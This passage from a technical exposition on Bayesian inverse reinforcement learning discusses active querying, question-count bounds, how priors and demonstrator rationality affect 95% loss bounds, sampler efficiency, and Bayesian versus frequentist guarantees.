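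In the gridworld and the driving task, a "demonstration" is one action in one state, far less than the 100-step demonstrations Brown and Niekum use. The savings are therefore large compared with Hoeffding-type bounds, which require 65,000 to 3.7 million trajectories at these thresholds, but modest in absolute terms. A variant that stops once the policy beats a known baseline by a set margin needed demonstrations in 67% of the states, and Trinh and colleagues report similar figures for the main test.

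Eleven people then taught the learner through a web interface. The learner stopped after seeing 22% of the states in the gridworld and 25% in the driving task, while the other rules needed 45% to 69%. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people choose more informative examples than the random ones in the simulations. Participants rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

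*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same quantile to choose which demonstration to request. The learner asks about the state from which its policy's loss has the highest quantile. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, this method reduced the number of states needed by about 13%. It can choose a poor state to ask about, because a large possible loss from that state may come from a decision much later in the episode.

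Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the question expected to reveal most about where the current policy goes wrong. They also bound the expected number of questions until the posterior probability of a loss above $\varepsilon$ is at most $\delta$. For every state and action, the learner is unsure whether its own choice is worse by nothing, a little or a lot. The total uncertainty is finite. As long as the target is unmet, some question removes at least a minimum amount of it, so the expected number of questions is at most

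$$\frac{4\,h_{\max}\,A^2(A-1)^3S}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-c(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2},\qquad h_{\max}\le SA(A-1)\ln3 .$$

With 100 states, four actions, $c=4$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, the worst-case formula gives about 1.5 trillion questions. In the paper's experiment on a 10 by 10 grid with two starting states, a version that weights each state by how often the policy visits it reached the target within 50 questions. The formula is useless for predicting how many questions the learner will ask, but the learner doesn't need it, because it can check the posterior after each answer.

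Melo and Lopes proved in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under suitable conditions, a learner with a finite list of candidate rewards converges exponentially fast in the number of questions it asks.

### What the 95% depends on

If the prior favours the path reward by 9 to 1, the learner needs a lead of three left presses instead of two. More data soon outweigh a mistaken prior of this kind, but no amount of data can raise the probability of a reward that the prior sets to zero. In places the demonstrator never visits, the learner can rely only on the prior. Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior throughout and left the effect of other priors to future work.

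**The demonstrator's rationality.** Suppose the learner assumes that the demonstrator presses the better button 90% of the time, and stops once one button leads by two presses. If the assumption is right, the learner chooses the wrong button 1.2% of the time, which is exactly the error probability given by its posterior. If the demonstrator presses the better button only 60% of the time, the learner chooses the wrong button 31% of the time, but its posterior still gives an error probability of 1.2%.

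Brown and Niekum saw this effect when their demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. With $c=50$, the bound was often below the true loss. With $c$ between 1 and 10, it was highly accurate and still tighter than the feature-based bound. Trinh and colleagues found that false stops remained below 5% until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal. (A wrong temperature also biases the learned reward, as described earlier.)

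Brown and Niekum explain in their appendix that they delete repeated state-action pairs because the posterior was sensitive to pairs that appeared very often. This is fairly harmless when the demonstrator is optimal. At the junction, however, deleting repeats would reduce nine left presses and one right press to one of each, and the posterior would return to 50%.

Losses grow in proportion to the reward, so a bound in reward units can't be interpreted until the scale is fixed. Requiring the absolute weights to sum to 1 only partly solves this. For example, weights of 1 for the street and 0 for the path meet this requirement, as do weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Both favour the street, but always pressing right loses 8 under the first pair and 4 under the second. Dividing each loss by the random policy's loss under the same reward gives 200% in both cases. This ratio is undefined when the reward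 makes all policies equal, because the random policy's loss is then zero.

The order-statistics step assumes independent samples, but successive samples from a Markov chain are correlated. If the 495 rewards carry only as much information as 50 independent ones, even the largest loss is not a 95% confidence bound, because such a bound requires at least 59 independent samples.

Independent samples can take a long time to draw with Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, which solves a decision problem for every proposed reward. The sampler in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) proposes action values instead and calculates the reward from them in one step. On a grid with 144 states and a separate reward for each, this cut the time per effectively independent sample from 246 seconds to 0.77. Collecting 59 of them would take about four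 hours with the old sampler and 45 seconds with the new one. Bajgar and colleagues also checked that the chains agreed with one another, but this cannot detect a region that every chain has missed.

Faster methods replace sampling with a fitted bell-shaped distribution, and the fit can be far too narrow. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues compare two of these with the 2024 sampler on 100 random gridworlds, with five demonstrations of five steps each. They counted how often a state's true reward fell inside its 90% interval:

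| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Sampling (2024) | 88.8% |
| QVIRL, the paper's new method | 90.1% |
| AVRIL, an earlier fast method | 52.1% |

AVRIL keeps a single estimate of the action values, so it leaves out much of the uncertainty. QVIRL models that uncertainty and also learns from the raw pixels of Atari games, where no exact posterior samples are available for comparison. Even in the gridworlds, QVIRL was weaker in the tail, which a quantile bound uses. Policies optimised against its worst cases did less well in the worst 10% of sampled rewards than policies based on the sampler.

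The same experiment shows how conservative the posterior can be. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100, the truly optimal policy averaged −4.1 over the worst 10% of sampled rewards, because it crosses states that the demonstrations never reached and the posterior gives some probability to rewards that make some of those states harmful.

### Two meanings of 95%

Let $b(D)$ be the bound computed from the demonstrations, and $\mathrm{loss}_r$ the loss of the learned policy under reward $r$. The Bayesian statement and the frequentist one used in the rest of the theory are

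$$P_{r\mid D}\big(\mathrm{loss}_r\le b(D)\big)\ge0.95\qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{D\mid r^*}\big(\mathrm{loss}_{r^*}\le b(D)\big)\ge0.95\ \text{ for every } r^*.$$

A Bayesian bound treats the demonstrations as fixed and the reward as uncertain, whereas a frequentist guarantee treats the reward as fixed and the demonstrations as random, and must hold even for the least favourable reward.

Because the bound treats the demonstrations as fixed, the learner may choose its policy after seeing them, or check the bound after each one, without a union bound over policies or stopping times. However, the 95% guarantee holds on average over rewards drawn from the prior and can fail for a particular reward. Suppose the prior gives the street reward 99%, but the path is really the goal. If the first demonstration is a left press, which has probability 10%, the learner certifies that always pressing left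 loses nothing, when it loses 8. If it is a right press, the learner gets a bound of 8, which is correct. The certificate therefore holds in 90% of datasets for this reward, and in 99.9% on average over the prior.

In larger problems, a 95% Bayesian region can have almost no chance of containing the truth. *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors* (Knapik et al., 2011) shows this for the recovery of an unknown function from indirect, noisy measurements. When the prior assumes a smoother function than the true one, the chance can fall to zero as data accumulate. Rougher priors give regions that are wider than necessary but reliable. IRL has no comparable theory yet. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mandyam, Li et al., 2023) proves that the posterior of its method concentrates on rewards equivalent to the true one, but does not establish how fast.

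This distinction also affects how to interpret the 98% in Brown and Niekum's table. They drew the true weights at random from the same kind of distribution they used as the prior, and set $c$ to match an optimal demonstrator. With a correct sampler, a 95% quantile must hold in about 95% of cases, so the experiment mainly tests the sampler. Testing the frequentist property would mean fixing one reward at a time, simulating many sets of demonstrations for each, and reporting the worst failure rate across rewards instead of the average.
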